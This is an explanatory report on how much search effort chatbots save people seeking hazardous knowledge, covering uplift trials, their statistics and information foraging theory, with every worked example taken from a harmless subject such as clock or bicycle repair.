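# How Much Search Effort Chatbots Save People Seeking Hazardous Knowledge, and How It Is Measured

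## What is search cost, and why does it matter for hazardous know-how?

Search cost is the time, effort and money that a person spends finding, reading and checking information for a task. It is low for a cook looking for an egg substitute for a cake and high for a historian tracing a family through parish records. Libraries reduced search cost, web search reduced it much further, and chatbots, which answer typed questions in ordinary prose, may be reducing it again. A chatbot runs on a large language model (an LLM, or just "model"), a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of existing text.

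For most subjects, a lower search cost is a convenience. It becomes a security question when the information could help someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. Since 2023, AI developers and research groups have been studying how much a chatbot would help such a person.

Some early sceptics doubted that chatbots would help bad actors at all. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, describes their argument that a chatbot could not give a bad actor any knowledge they couldn't already find through ordinary search engines.

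The trouble with this argument is that public information can still take a lot of work to find and use. A fact may be in a paper the searcher wouldn't think to look for, described in unfamiliar technical terms and contradicted by other sources. The searcher has to find it, understand it, combine it with other facts and check the result. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, makes roughly this reply in the same article. He sees a stark difference between getting a synthesis in response to a typed question and searching for the pieces alone, probably without success.

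As a harmless example, suppose someone inherits a pendulum clock that has stopped. Everything needed to repair it is online, in scanned manuals, hobbyists' forums and videos. The owner spends three hours working out what kind of clock it is and what its parts are called, two hours reading and one hour checking the advice, so the search cost is six hours. With a chatbot as well as the web, the search takes two hours, mostly spent checking. The marginal search cost removed is the part of the search cost that the chatbot saves compared with the tools the person would otherwise have used. Here it is four hours.

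That figure depends on the baseline, which is the set of resources a person without the chatbot is allowed to use. Most studies use the web without AI tools, but other baselines can change the figure a good deal. A chatbot might save days for a clock owner who has only a public library, but no time for one whose neighbour repairs clocks.

Saving four hours may also not matter much to a determined person with months to spare. It matters more when the longer search would have made the person give up or settle for a wrong answer, because the person then succeeds where they would otherwise have failed. This is why researchers mostly measure what people achieve with and without a model, and focus less on how long they take.

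Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from having an AI model in addition to a stated baseline. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) made this comparison a design principle because a model's ability to produce worrying information does not show that it makes the information more accessible than the internet already does. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, likewise define uplift as a marginal increase in a non-expert's ability relative to public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They suggest that a model might help by reducing the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan, which is close to the idea of search cost.

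Others use "uplift" more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND applies the term to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute associates uplift studies with harmful tasks and bad actors. The word also implies that AI helps the user, but an experiment may find that the model had no effect or made people perform worse.

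Uplift and search cost are related, but one can't be inferred directly from the other. A chatbot that saves the clock's owner four hours produces uplift only if those hours go into a better repair. The uplift studies were not designed around search cost, although OpenAI did record how long people took, so reading their results as evidence about searching is an interpretation, and usually not one the researchers offer.

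### Finding, understanding and carrying out

Search is only part of completing a task. The clock's owner must find the right manual and then understand it, which means knowing what an escapement is (the part that lets the gears advance one tick at a time) and recognising bad advice. The repair itself takes steady hands, the right tools, spare parts and the money to buy them. Search cost covers finding the information and much of the work of understanding it, but very little of carrying out the task.

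Research on hazardous knowledge also separates finding information from being able to use it. OpenAI warned that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat, and that its study did not test whether anybody could physically make one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a report on a recently developed model, notes that a higher score on a test of chemistry knowledge does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability. Chatbots may still help with more than finding information. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes possible uplift in analysis, experimental design, laboratory work and interpreting results. A model might help with each of these to a very different degree, which is a reason to measure them separately.

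A hypothetical example shows why it matters which steps a chatbot helps with. If half of all beginners find the right clock manual, half of those understand it, and one in ten of those who understand it can do the repair, then 2.5% of beginners end up with a working clock. If a chatbot raises the first two figures to 90% and leaves the third unchanged, the total rises to 8.1%. Success has more than tripled, but over nine in ten beginners still fail, and no further improvement in searching or explaining could raise the total above 10%. It is reasonable both to worry about the tripling and to take comfort from the limit.

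Much of the argument about that last step concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and that is hard to convey in text. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which words and formulas can express. A written protocol contains only the explicit part of its writers' knowledge. Some of the rest is unconscious, so an expert may do something essential without noticing it and be unable to write it down. Some is spread across a team, with no single member having all of it. People also need to adapt instructions to their own laboratory, because water, equipment and reagents differ from one laboratory to the next.

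Good instructions don't give people the skill to carry them out, just as a good recipe book does not turn its reader into a Michelin-starred chef, an analogy Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) use in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Researchers disagree about how high a barrier this lack of skill is, and Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, are among those who challenge its importance.

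Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that people who lack a grounding in a subject cannot judge whether a model's guidance is accurate. For them, a chatbot may reduce the effort of finding an answer but not the effort of checking it. It may even make checking harder, because a fluent wrong answer gives a beginner little reason to doubt it.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers cannot tell whether chatbots help by comparing people who choose to use them with people who do not, because the two groups already differ. Chatbot users may be younger, more motivated or better with computers, and any of these differences could explain why they do well.

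A randomised controlled trial avoids the problem by randomly assigning people from one pool to two groups. The control group uses a baseline, such as the web, and the treatment group uses the same baseline plus the model. People still differ in talent, patience and prior knowledge, but random assignment spreads these differences across both groups without favouring either. The model is then the only systematic difference between the groups, so if the treatment group does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

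*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the web alone (76 people) or the web plus LLMs (77 people) during eight weeks of practical tasks. Everyone received the same four hours of LLM training before assignment, so the groups did not differ in training. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. When 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, the researchers kept them in the main analysis and counted them as not having completed the tasks. Dropping them would have biased the comparison if frustrated people had quit one group more often than the other.

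Not every uplift study assigns people this way throughout. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten of their 57 participants alternate between tasks with models and tasks without them. Comparing people with themselves controls for differences in ability, but it controls less well for changes during the study, such as a habit picked up with the chatbot that carries over into the next task without it.

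It is hard to make chatbot access the only difference between the groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that people in a control group can use commercial chatbots at home. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on the laptops they supplied and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the web group later reported occasionally using AI tools for help. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

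### Reading the results

In a hypothetical trial based on the clock example, each group has 100 beginners. Five people in the web group get their clock running, compared with 17 in the chatbot group. Researchers can report this result in three ways, which give quite different numbers.

The simplest measure is the difference between the success rates. Here it is 17% minus 5%, or 12 percentage points, which means 12 extra working clocks for every 100 people who have the chatbot. The risk ratio is 17% divided by 5%, or 3.4, so people with the chatbot succeed 3.4 times as often. (The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the event is usually an illness.) The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds are 17 to 83 (about 0.205) for the chatbot group and 5 to 95 (about 0.053) for the web group, so the odds ratio is about 3.9.

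Here the two ratios are close because success is rare in both groups, but they diverge as success becomes more common. If success rose from 50% to 80%, the risk ratio would be 1.6 and the odds ratio 4, so reading the odds ratio as "four times as likely" would greatly overstate the effect. Neither ratio shows the absolute increase in success. A rise from 0.05% to 0.17% has the same risk ratio of 3.4 as the clock trial, but it means about one extra success for every 800 people.

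All these figures depend partly on chance, since another 200 beginners would have produced slightly different counts. A confidence interval gives a range for the true value that allows for this. In the clock trial, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.3 to 8.9. The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio. Larger trials give narrower intervals. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, this one would run from about 2.5 to 4.6.

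A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. If the interval includes 1, researchers will usually say that the result is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have produced it. This is a much weaker claim than "the chatbot made no difference". On the main outcome in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people with models succeeded and 5 of the 76 without, a risk ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half, and nine successes in all are too few to tell which.

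Studies in this field often have too few participants, and there is no agreement on how to handle this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most such studies to be too small for conventional significance tests, and proposes weighing observations of how participants worked alongside the numerical results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter test for new claims, accepting only results that would occur by chance less than once in 200 trials if the model had no effect, rather than the usual once in 20. A laboratory study with a dozen participants is very unlikely to meet that standard unless the effect is very large.

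Nearly all the published trials on hazardous knowledge concern biology. Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies with human participants from 2023 to 2026, including their own, and nine deal only or mainly with biology. The list does not cover cybersecurity, where researchers have also run uplift trials. Results from biology may not apply to other fields. When Gupta and colleagues tested four fields with one method, the results differed from field to field.

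Published studies also deliberately give little detail. OpenAI withheld its list of tasks because circulating it could do harm, and in doing so acknowledged that search costs matter. For the same reason, this report gives only aggregate results, such as success rates and average scores, and takes every worked example from a harmless subject.

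## How does information foraging theory put a number on searching?

Researchers can use information foraging theory to break a total search time, such as the six hours the clock's owner spent, into parts and work out how much time a change in each part would save. The theory treats someone looking for information rather like an animal looking for food, and it takes most of its mathematics from biology.

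### From birds to document browsers

Optimal foraging theory dates from 1966, when biologists began calculating which foods an animal should eat and where it should look for them. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, explains that evolution should have favoured animals that forage efficiently, so biologists can calculate the most efficient behaviour and check whether real animals come close to it. Ideally, biologists would measure efficiency by how much an animal contributes to the next generation, but that is hard to observe, so they usually use energy gained per minute instead.

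Food tends to come in patches, such as berry bushes or flowers. A hummingbird gets nectar quickly from a fresh flower, then more slowly as the flower empties, so at some point it does better to fly to another. In the 1970s, researchers at Oxford watched birds feeding at artificial patches in aviaries. As the theory predicted, the birds stayed longer at each patch when the next one took longer to reach, and left sooner when the habitat was richer overall.

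Pirolli and Card (1995), at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), applied the same reasoning to people in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*. Information also comes in patches, which are places where useful information is clustered, such as a book, a website or a set of search results. A searcher spends time getting to a patch, then spends time extracting what is in it, and has to decide when to move on.

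Pirolli and Card's test case was Scatter/Gather, a program for browsing large document collections. It sorts a collection into about ten clusters of similar documents and shows some typical words and three typical titles for each. The user picks the promising clusters ("gather"), and the program divides their contents into ten new clusters ("scatter"). At any point the user can instead open a cluster and read its titles. To find out how long each step took, Pirolli and Card filmed four PARC researchers, themselves included, searching a collection of over a million documents for an hour. They counted each relevant document as one unit of value.

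They then calculated the best sequence of moves, which is to regroup early on, when the clusters still contain a low share of relevant documents, and read titles later. Scatter/Gather listed the titles within a cluster in no useful order, so relevant ones turned up at a steady rate from top to bottom. The analysis suggested that if the program listed the titles most likely to be relevant first, users could quickly collect the best documents in a cluster and skip the rest.

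*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) expanded this work into a general theory, with models for how long to stay in a patch, how to judge a source before opening it, and which kinds of source to pursue.

### The rate of gain

The basic quantity is the rate of gain, R, which is the value a searcher collects per minute. Let G be the total value collected, in whatever unit suits the task, TB the total time spent between patches and TW the total time spent within them. Then

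R = G / (TB + TW)

This describes a search that has already happened. To predict one, the searcher needs averages for a single patch: the gain g, the between-patch cost tB (the time it takes to find and reach the next source) and the within-patch time tW (the time spent extracting information once there). In a total of TB minutes between patches, the searcher reaches TB/tB patches. Each yields g and takes tW minutes, so G is g × TB/tB and TW is tW × TB/tB. Putting these into the first formula gives

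R = (g × TB/tB) / (TB + tW × TB/tB)

and multiplying the top and bottom by tB/TB leaves

R = g / (tB + tW)

This is a form of what biologists call Holling's disc equation. In *Information foraging theory*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, Bryant (2014) explains that the equation leaves out physical effort, which is tiny for someone sitting at a desk. Mental effort tends to increase with time spent, so time can stand in for both.

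Suppose someone is repairing an old bicycle, and each useful source takes six minutes to find, takes four minutes to read and contains two facts they need. The rate is 2/(6 + 4), or 0.2 facts a minute. If a better search engine cuts the finding time to one minute, the rate doubles to 2/(1 + 4), or 0.4. Cutting the finding time to zero would raise the rate only to 2/4, or 0.5, because each source would still take four minutes to read. In general, as the finding time tB falls towards zero, the rate R rises only as far as g/tW.

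By the same figures, an owner who needs twenty facts for the repair takes 100 minutes at the original rate and 50 minutes with the better search engine, so the marginal search cost removed is 50 minutes. Instant access to sources would save only another ten, because the remaining 40 minutes are spent reading. Halving the reading time saves 20 minutes with either search engine, which is a fifth of the slower search and two fifths of the faster one. This matters for chatbots because web search has already made many sources quick to reach.

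The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that finding and reading are separate activities and that the searcher roughly knows the averages. It also gives two facts from the tenth source the same value as two from the first, although later sources often repeat earlier ones.

### When to leave a source

So far we have treated the time spent on each source as fixed, but a reader can close a book at any page. The longer they stay, the less useful information they usually get per minute, because they have already taken the most useful parts. They waste time if they stay after little of use is left, or if they leave so early that they spend too much of their time moving between sources.

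According to the biologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate for the whole environment, counting travel time. Staying raises the forager's overall rate until that point and lowers it afterward.

To see this with numbers, suppose that the bicycle's owner has collected 2√t facts after t minutes with a source. That means two facts after one minute, four after four minutes and six after nine. The rate at which new facts are arriving at time t is the slope of this curve, 1/√t. The average rate, including the time taken to find the source, is 2√t/(tB + t). The best time to leave is when the two are equal:

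1/√t = 2√t / (tB + t)

Multiplying both sides by √t and by (tB + t) gives tB + t = 2t, so t = tB. For this curve, the best time to stay at a source equals the time it takes to find the next one.

If finding a source (the between-patch time) takes nine minutes, the owner should read each source for nine minutes, collecting six facts every 18 minutes, or one every three minutes. Cutting the between-patch time to one minute shortens the best reading time to one minute as well, and the owner then collects two facts every two minutes, or one a minute, which is triple the earlier rate.

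Much of that improvement depends on spending less time reading each source. An owner who gets the faster search engine but keeps reading each source for nine minutes will collect six facts every ten minutes. That is 0.6 facts a minute, up from about 0.33 but well short of 1, so the owner gets only two fifths of the possible improvement. Smaller misjudgements matter less. When sources take nine minutes to find, reading each one for 18 minutes instead of nine lowers the rate by only about 6%.

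The best length of stay also depends on how sources improve. If every source yielded twice as much at every moment, making the curve 4√t, the rate would double but the best stay would not change. Putting the best material first, as Pirolli and Card suggested for Scatter/Gather, can make a shorter stay worthwhile because the gains come early and then tail off.

### Information scent

People don't usually know what a source contains until they open it, so they guess from its title, the snippet under a search result or the words on a link. In information foraging theory, these cues are called information scent. People may use them to guess how useful the source is, how much effort it will take or where it might lead. *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) compared a model of this guessing with records of people using Scatter/Gather.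 Later, Card, Pirolli and colleagues recorded people's clicks and spoken thoughts during web tasks and found that scent strongly affected the paths they took.

Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, turned the idea into a program that simulates a person browsing. The program calculates a link's "scent", meaning how strongly it relates to the user's goal, from how often words occur together in a large collection of text. Suppose that "derailleur" appears on one page in 1,000 overall, but on one in 20 of the pages that mention "gears". The two words then occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm of that ratio measures the strength of their association. The program adds up the associations between every word in the goal and every word on the link. It gives each word less weight as the link gets longer, so a link of 40 words has little advantage over one of 20.

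The program then chooses among the links with some randomness, since people don't always pick the best one. A link's chance of being the choice is

e^(its scent) / (the sum of e^(scent) over all the links)

Three links with scents of 3, 2 and 1 would therefore have chances of being clicked of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A middling link may be anywhere from unlikely to very likely to attract a click, depending on how good the other links on the page are.

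The first version of SNIF-ACT evaluated every link on a page before choosing one. Fu and Pirolli compared its rankings with the records of four people doing two tasks each. Of 91 clicks, 19 went to the link that the program ranked first and 15 to the one it ranked second. A link's position on the page predicted clicks less well. Fu and Pirolli also expected people to leave a site when its scent faded. The average scent dropped just before people left, but there were few departures and the drop was far from statistically significant (p = 0.56). This is thin evidence for what Bryant describes as a strong result.

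The second version reads links one at a time and clicks when it has found one that is good enough. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, called this kind of choice "satisficing". If the links on a page are much worse than those on earlier pages, the program becomes more likely to go back. Fu and Pirolli tested this version on 74 people browsing either Yahoo's help pages or PARC's internal website. It accounted for 91% of the variation in how often people clicked each link on the Yahoo site and 69% on the PARC site, compared with 62% and 35% for the first version. It also predicted where people would turn back well (80% and 73%). These figures somewhat overstate the program's accuracy, because the researchers left out rarely visited pages and, whenever the program took a different path, put it back on the one that people had followed.

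They also let both versions search without this correction. In four of the eight tasks on the PARC site, no participant found the right page. The second version never found it either, but the first version, which looks at every link, found it in 7% to 24% of its attempts. Fu and Pirolli think some of the right links were probably near the bottom of a page, below the point where people stopped looking. The researchers had also asked participants not to use the site's search feature, so they had to rely on links.

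*Modeling Trial-and-Error Navigation With a Sequential Decision Model of Information Scent* (Jin, Bai and Oulasvirta, 2026) describes a simulated user that has to inspect a link to learn its scent, gets only a noisy reading and gradually forgets it. Each step carries a small penalty, and the simulated user learns by trial and error which habits work. Like real people, it clicks too early, takes wrong turns and goes back. Jin and colleagues conclude that such mistakes can come from a sensible use of limited time and memory. They criticise SNIF-ACT for considering only the page in front of the user and never planning ahead.

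### How small losses of accuracy add up

Misleading scent can make a search far longer, because one wrong click leads to a page with more links that may also mislead. Suppose a searcher wrongly enters a part of a website that is six levels deep, with ten links on every page. None of these links leads to the right page, but each has some chance of looking as if it does, and the searcher follows every link that looks right.

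If that chance is 5%, each wrong page leads on average to half a further wrong page, and the detour is about two pages long. At 10%, each leads to one more, and the detour is six pages long. At 20%, each leads to two more, and the searcher visits 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 pages. Quadrupling the error rate from 5% to 20% therefore makes the detour about 32 times as long.

With ten links on a page, the turning point is an error rate of 10%, because above that each wrong page leads, on average, to more than one other. Bryant reports a similar pattern in Pirolli's own calculations. Below an error rate of about 10%, the number of pages a person must visit hardly depends on how deep the target is, but above it the number climbs steeply with depth. These calculations are about imaginary websites, so the exact threshold may not hold on the real web.

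In *Modeling Information Navigation*, Miller and Remington (2004) tried to explain why earlier studies of real users disagreed about how to organise a site. Experiments with menus had favoured about eight choices per page, even if that meant more levels. But a study of web pages had found that people were slower with three levels of eight links than with two levels of 16 and 32, although both arrangements lead to 512 pages. Miller and Remington simulated a user who clicks on any link that seems likely enough, and varied how clear the labels were. The simulation matched the menu experiments when labels were clear and the web study when they were less reliable. Extra levels do little harm if every label is clear, but if some are unclear, each level adds another chance to choose the wrong link.

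Scent also depends on the reader. A link marked "bottom bracket" is an obvious choice for a bicycle mechanic fixing a creaking crank but means nothing to most other people. The same website can therefore be quick for one person to search and very slow for another.

### Which sources to use, and when to improve them

The diet model identifies which kinds of source are worth a searcher's time. It ranks them by profitability, the value they yield per minute of handling. The searcher starts with the most profitable kind and adds the next one only if its profitability at least matches the rate of gain from the kinds already on the list.

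Bryant retells Pirolli's example of a woman who runs a small business by email. Each order earns her $10, and one junk email in 100 contains an offer that saves her $10. Every email takes a minute to read, so reading junk email is worth an average of ten cents a minute. When orders arrive once every four hours, reading only orders earns her $10 per 241 minutes, or about four cents a minute, so the junk is worth reading too. When orders arrive once an hour, she earns $10 per 61 minutes, or about 16 cents a minute, and should ignore the junk.

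Whether she should read junk email depends on how often good emails arrive, not on how much junk there is. If junk isn't worth a minute of her time, getting more of it doesn't change that. The fewer good sources a searcher has, the more willing she should be to accept worse ones. The model assumes she can recognise junk without opening it, which in practice depends on scent.

People can also do work or use tools that change their information environment so that later searching yields more per minute. The theory calls this enrichment. Bryant distinguishes between reducing the time between patches, for example by saving links to useful sites, and getting more out of each patch, for example by adding keywords that bring up a higher share of relevant results.

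Enrichment takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more time later. If the bicycle's owner spends 30 minutes listing good repair sites, and the list cuts the time needed to find each source from six minutes to one, the average time per fact in the earlier example falls from five minutes to two and a half. The owner recovers the 30 minutes after twelve facts. An owner who needs twenty facts saves 20 minutes overall, but one who only wants to know the right tyre pressure loses nearly half an hour. Someone who uses a list that another cyclist has already made finds each source faster without spending the 30 minutes.

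### Where people depart from the optimum

Pirolli and Card used the best possible search as a benchmark for what the environment makes possible. They expected real searchers, who have limited time and knowledge, to settle for something reasonable. Animals seem to do much the same. Pyke judges that foraging theory has been good at predicting the direction in which behaviour changes but less good at predicting the size of the change.

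Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Fishing for the Right Words*, tested how well people decide when to move on. They gave 60 German speakers a series of nine-letter strings and paid them €0.20 for every German noun they could make from each one. Each string was a patch, with some words that took longer to find than others. Participants could ask for a new string whenever they liked, but had to wait 25 seconds for it and could not go back. The session lasted up to an hour, and the researchers left the first 20 minutes out of their analysis to give people time to learn the task.

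Most people stayed too long. The median stay was 138 seconds. If everyone had left each string after 70% of the time they spent on it, they would have found words about 10% faster overall, and 50 of the 60 people would have done better. Wilke and colleagues had found the same tendency in an earlier experiment with a computer fishing game, and they note that nearly all studies of animals find it too.

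The experiment also tested whether people adapt to their surroundings. Half of the participants got strings of similar quality, and the other half got a mixture of very good and very poor ones. In the mixed condition, finding a word suggests that the string is a good one, which is a reason to stay. When the strings are all similar, finding a word mainly means that there is one fewer left to find. People should therefore have responded differently in the two conditions, but in both, each word they found kept them on the string for about 13 seconds longer. One analysis found a small difference in the expected direction, of borderline statistical significance.

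People still used cues to decide when to leave a string of letters. They became more likely to leave as the time since their last word grew, and they stayed longer with strings made of common letters, which tended to contain more words, so the letters worked as a kind of scent. But Wilke's participants were searching their own memories, and someone reading web pages may behave differently.

Bryant describes related experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth, whose participants could switch back and forth between two puzzles. Under the rule that best fitted their behaviour, a person starts a puzzle with a limited amount of time, gains a little more with each success, and switches when the time runs out. Duggan and Payne also found that people who skim a text read each section until it stops being useful enough and then jump to the next. This works well if the start of a section is a fair guide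 to the rest, but readers may miss an important sentence at the end.

These habits matter for any estimate of how much time a new tool saves, because the formulas assume that people adjust perfectly, and most will adjust only partly. Someone who keeps their old habits will save less time with a faster tool than the theory predicts, but someone who was searching very inefficiently before may save more if the new tool makes the choices for them.

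### What counts as a gain?

The hardest quantity to measure is g, the value of the information found, because it depends on the task and on what the searcher already knows, whereas the calories in food are the same whoever eats it. A page on brake cables is useful to someone fixing brakes but not to someone fixing a puncture, and it is much less useful on a second reading.

The value of information can sometimes be measured in money. Bryant gives Pirolli's example of a shopper who visits a price comparison site, where the value of the information is the money saved minus the cost of looking. If a saddle costs $60 in one shop and the shopper spends $5 worth of time finding the same one for $45, the search was worth $10. Most searches can't be priced this way, so Pirolli and Card counted relevant documents instead, and the bicycle examples count facts. Both methods treat every item as equally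 valuable and ignore accuracy, so a false fact that looks useful would raise the rate of gain as much as a true one.

Counting facts works especially badly when a task needs several of them at once. If refitting a bicycle's rear wheel takes ten facts, an owner who has nine is 90% done by the count but still can't ride the bicycle. The tenth fact is then worth more than all the others. A higher rate of gain makes the owner more likely to find it before giving up, but how much more likely depends on which fact is missing and how hard it is to find.

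Pyke points out that for some animals the average rate of feeding may matter less than whether they have eaten enough to survive the night. Minimising the risk of falling short can require different choices from maximising the average. For a person with a definite goal, the risk of falling short is often the better measure, and it is closer to what uplift studies record when they count completed tasks. These studies don't record how many useful facts each participant found per minute, so explaining their results with foraging theory requires an assumption about how finding facts leads to completing tasks.

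## Which costs of searching does a chatbot remove, and which does it add?

A chatbot removes much of the work of finding, reading and combining sources, but it adds some work, mostly in deciding what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Researchers have compared chatbots with ordinary search on harmless tasks, such as choosing a car or a concert. Neither these experiments nor the research that applies foraging theory to chatbots deals with hazardous knowledge.

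Suppose a potted lemon tree's leaves are turning yellow, and its owner needs an hour on the web to find out why. These invented figures break down that hour and compare it with a search using a chatbot.

| Step | Web alone (minutes) | Chatbot (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the query | 8 | 3 |
| Judging which sources to open | 7 | 0 |
| Moving between sources | 5 | 0 |
| Reading | 25 | 5 |
| Combining what the sources say | 10 | 2 |
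| Checking | 5 | depends on the user |

### From question to answer

Web search works best for people who know the right words. The owner of a lemon tree with yellowing leaves may not know that gardeners call this chlorosis, or that it matters whether the veins stay green. The owner can tell a chatbot "my lemon tree looks ill", and it can supply the technical term.

People can also put a whole problem into one chatbot query. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) gave 90 people five pairs of cars and asked which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. Fifty-one used a search tool that ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the rest used an ordinary search engine. The researchers counted how many of five elements (two cars, two measurements and a calculation) each query contained. Queries averaged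 3.4 elements with the GPT-3.5 tool and 1.8 with the search engine, where many people looked up one car at a time.

Typing out a request to a chatbot takes effort, and the user has to know what to request. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had people choose a live event from a catalogue of several thousand in New York, with a chance of winning tickets. Some participants used menus and a keyword box, some used a chatbot, and some had both. The main analysis covers 362 people. Those with only the chatbot spent about 37% of their time writing messages and waiting for replies, compared with 3% for those with menus. The chatbot-only group also took longer overall (3.57 minutes against 2.75) and was less satisfied with the events they chose.

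The menus showed people what the catalogue contained, whereas chatbot users had to guess. One asked for food events, which the catalogue didn't include. On average, chatbot users searched 1.1 of the three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.87 for menu users. People who began with no particular event in mind valued their choice about $16 less with the chatbot than with the menus. Allu and Kagan found no significant difference among people looking for something specific.

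This experiment provides little evidence about how well a chatbot explains or combines information, because the chatbot could only return events from the catalogue. Newer models did no better than an old one, but the researchers changed only the model that worded the replies, not the system that found the events. People who had both the menus and the chatbot did about as well as people with menus alone. That is the more relevant comparison for uplift studies, which usually give the treatment group the web as well as a model.

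The next steps in a web search are judging sources by cues such as link labels and moving between them. A chatbot combines material from several sources, so the user doesn't have to visit any of them and spends almost no effort moving between them. This should save the most time where the cues are poor. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind people solve technical problems, found that forums took a lot of effort to search because of inconsistent terminology, vague link labels and quoted text mixed in with the replies. Ordinary search engines now combine sources too. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of Google searches in the United States in early 2026 ended without a click to a website.

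A chatbot also cuts reading time, which faster access to sources does not do. In the car experiment, people took an average of 1.6 minutes per decision with the model and 3.4 minutes with the search engine. On the four pairs that the model handled well, people were about equally accurate with the model (95%) and the search engine (92%).

A chatbot also does enrichment for its user. The tree's owner can ask it to list the possible causes, starting with the easiest to rule out. In *Information Farming*, Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue that this differs enough from foraging to need its own name. In their account, people "farm" information by planting a prompt, asking for more detail, trimming the result and "weeding" out errors. People put their effort into writing prompts and correcting answers instead of travelling between patches, and the paper expects them to get more information for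 less work. It is a conceptual argument that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

Browsing records suggest that people use chatbots and the web together. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), by two employees of the company Scrunch AI, analysed the web activity of volunteers in the United States and Britain. In about 37% of sessions that included a chatbot, people went back and forth between it and the web. In another 18% they visited the web only before using the chatbot, and in 10% only afterwards. People may therefore often use a chatbot to make sense of what they have already found, although the records show only when they visited each site, not why.

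### What people lose by reading less

People who skip the reading also miss what they would have learned from it. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants. According to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), the results support their theory that people who learn from a model's summary risk gaining shallower knowledge than people who use web search, even when the core facts are the same. They attribute this to searchers having to find and combine the sources themselves.

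In one experiment, participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 other people rated it without knowing how the writers had done their research. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the raters found advice based on model summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search. Melumad and Yun suggest that models may be less useful than web search for learning how to do something.

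Shallower knowledge would matter for anyone who has to carry out a task after reading about it, but rating written advice is an indirect way to test for it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with a strong reason to learn might ask a chatbot more questions and read the answers more carefully.

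### Judging an answer without its sources

People searching the web can see who published a page and whether other pages agree with it. A chatbot's answer often makes its sources less prominent and may leave out their disagreements, which can hide the most useful evidence. Bryant notes that evidence against a hypothesis is especially valuable to intelligence analysts because it narrows down the possible explanations faster. Similarly, if nine gardening sites attribute a tree's problem to a lack of iron and a tenth explains why that can't be right for a tree in fresh compost, the owner needs to see the tenth site's explanation.

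A fluent, well-organised answer has a strong information scent even when it is wrong. The fifth pair in the car experiment included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, because it gave the figure with the rear seats up. Of the people using the model, 47% chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Thirty of the 51 people with the model asked just one question, and 23 of those 30 chose wrongly. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was oddly small for a large car. The two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

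All eleven people who asked four or more questions on this task chose correctly. Narrower questions may have been easier for the model, but participants decided how many to ask, so these eleven may also have been more careful. Current models would probably make this mistake far less often than GPT-3.5 did, but it is less clear that people have become better at noticing mistakes.

Chatbots have also made mistakes on medical questions. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team assessed 888 answers from four chatbots to questions that patients might ask. Depending on the chatbot, the team judged 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers problematic and 5% to 13% unsafe. It did not compare these answers with what patients would have found by searching the web.

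In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested a way to make errors easier to notice. They had 120 people use a similar tool to compare three pairs of cars. For some, the tool highlighted in red any measurement to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted the more certain measurements in green. When the model got the third pair wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red highlighting and 58% of those with both colors.

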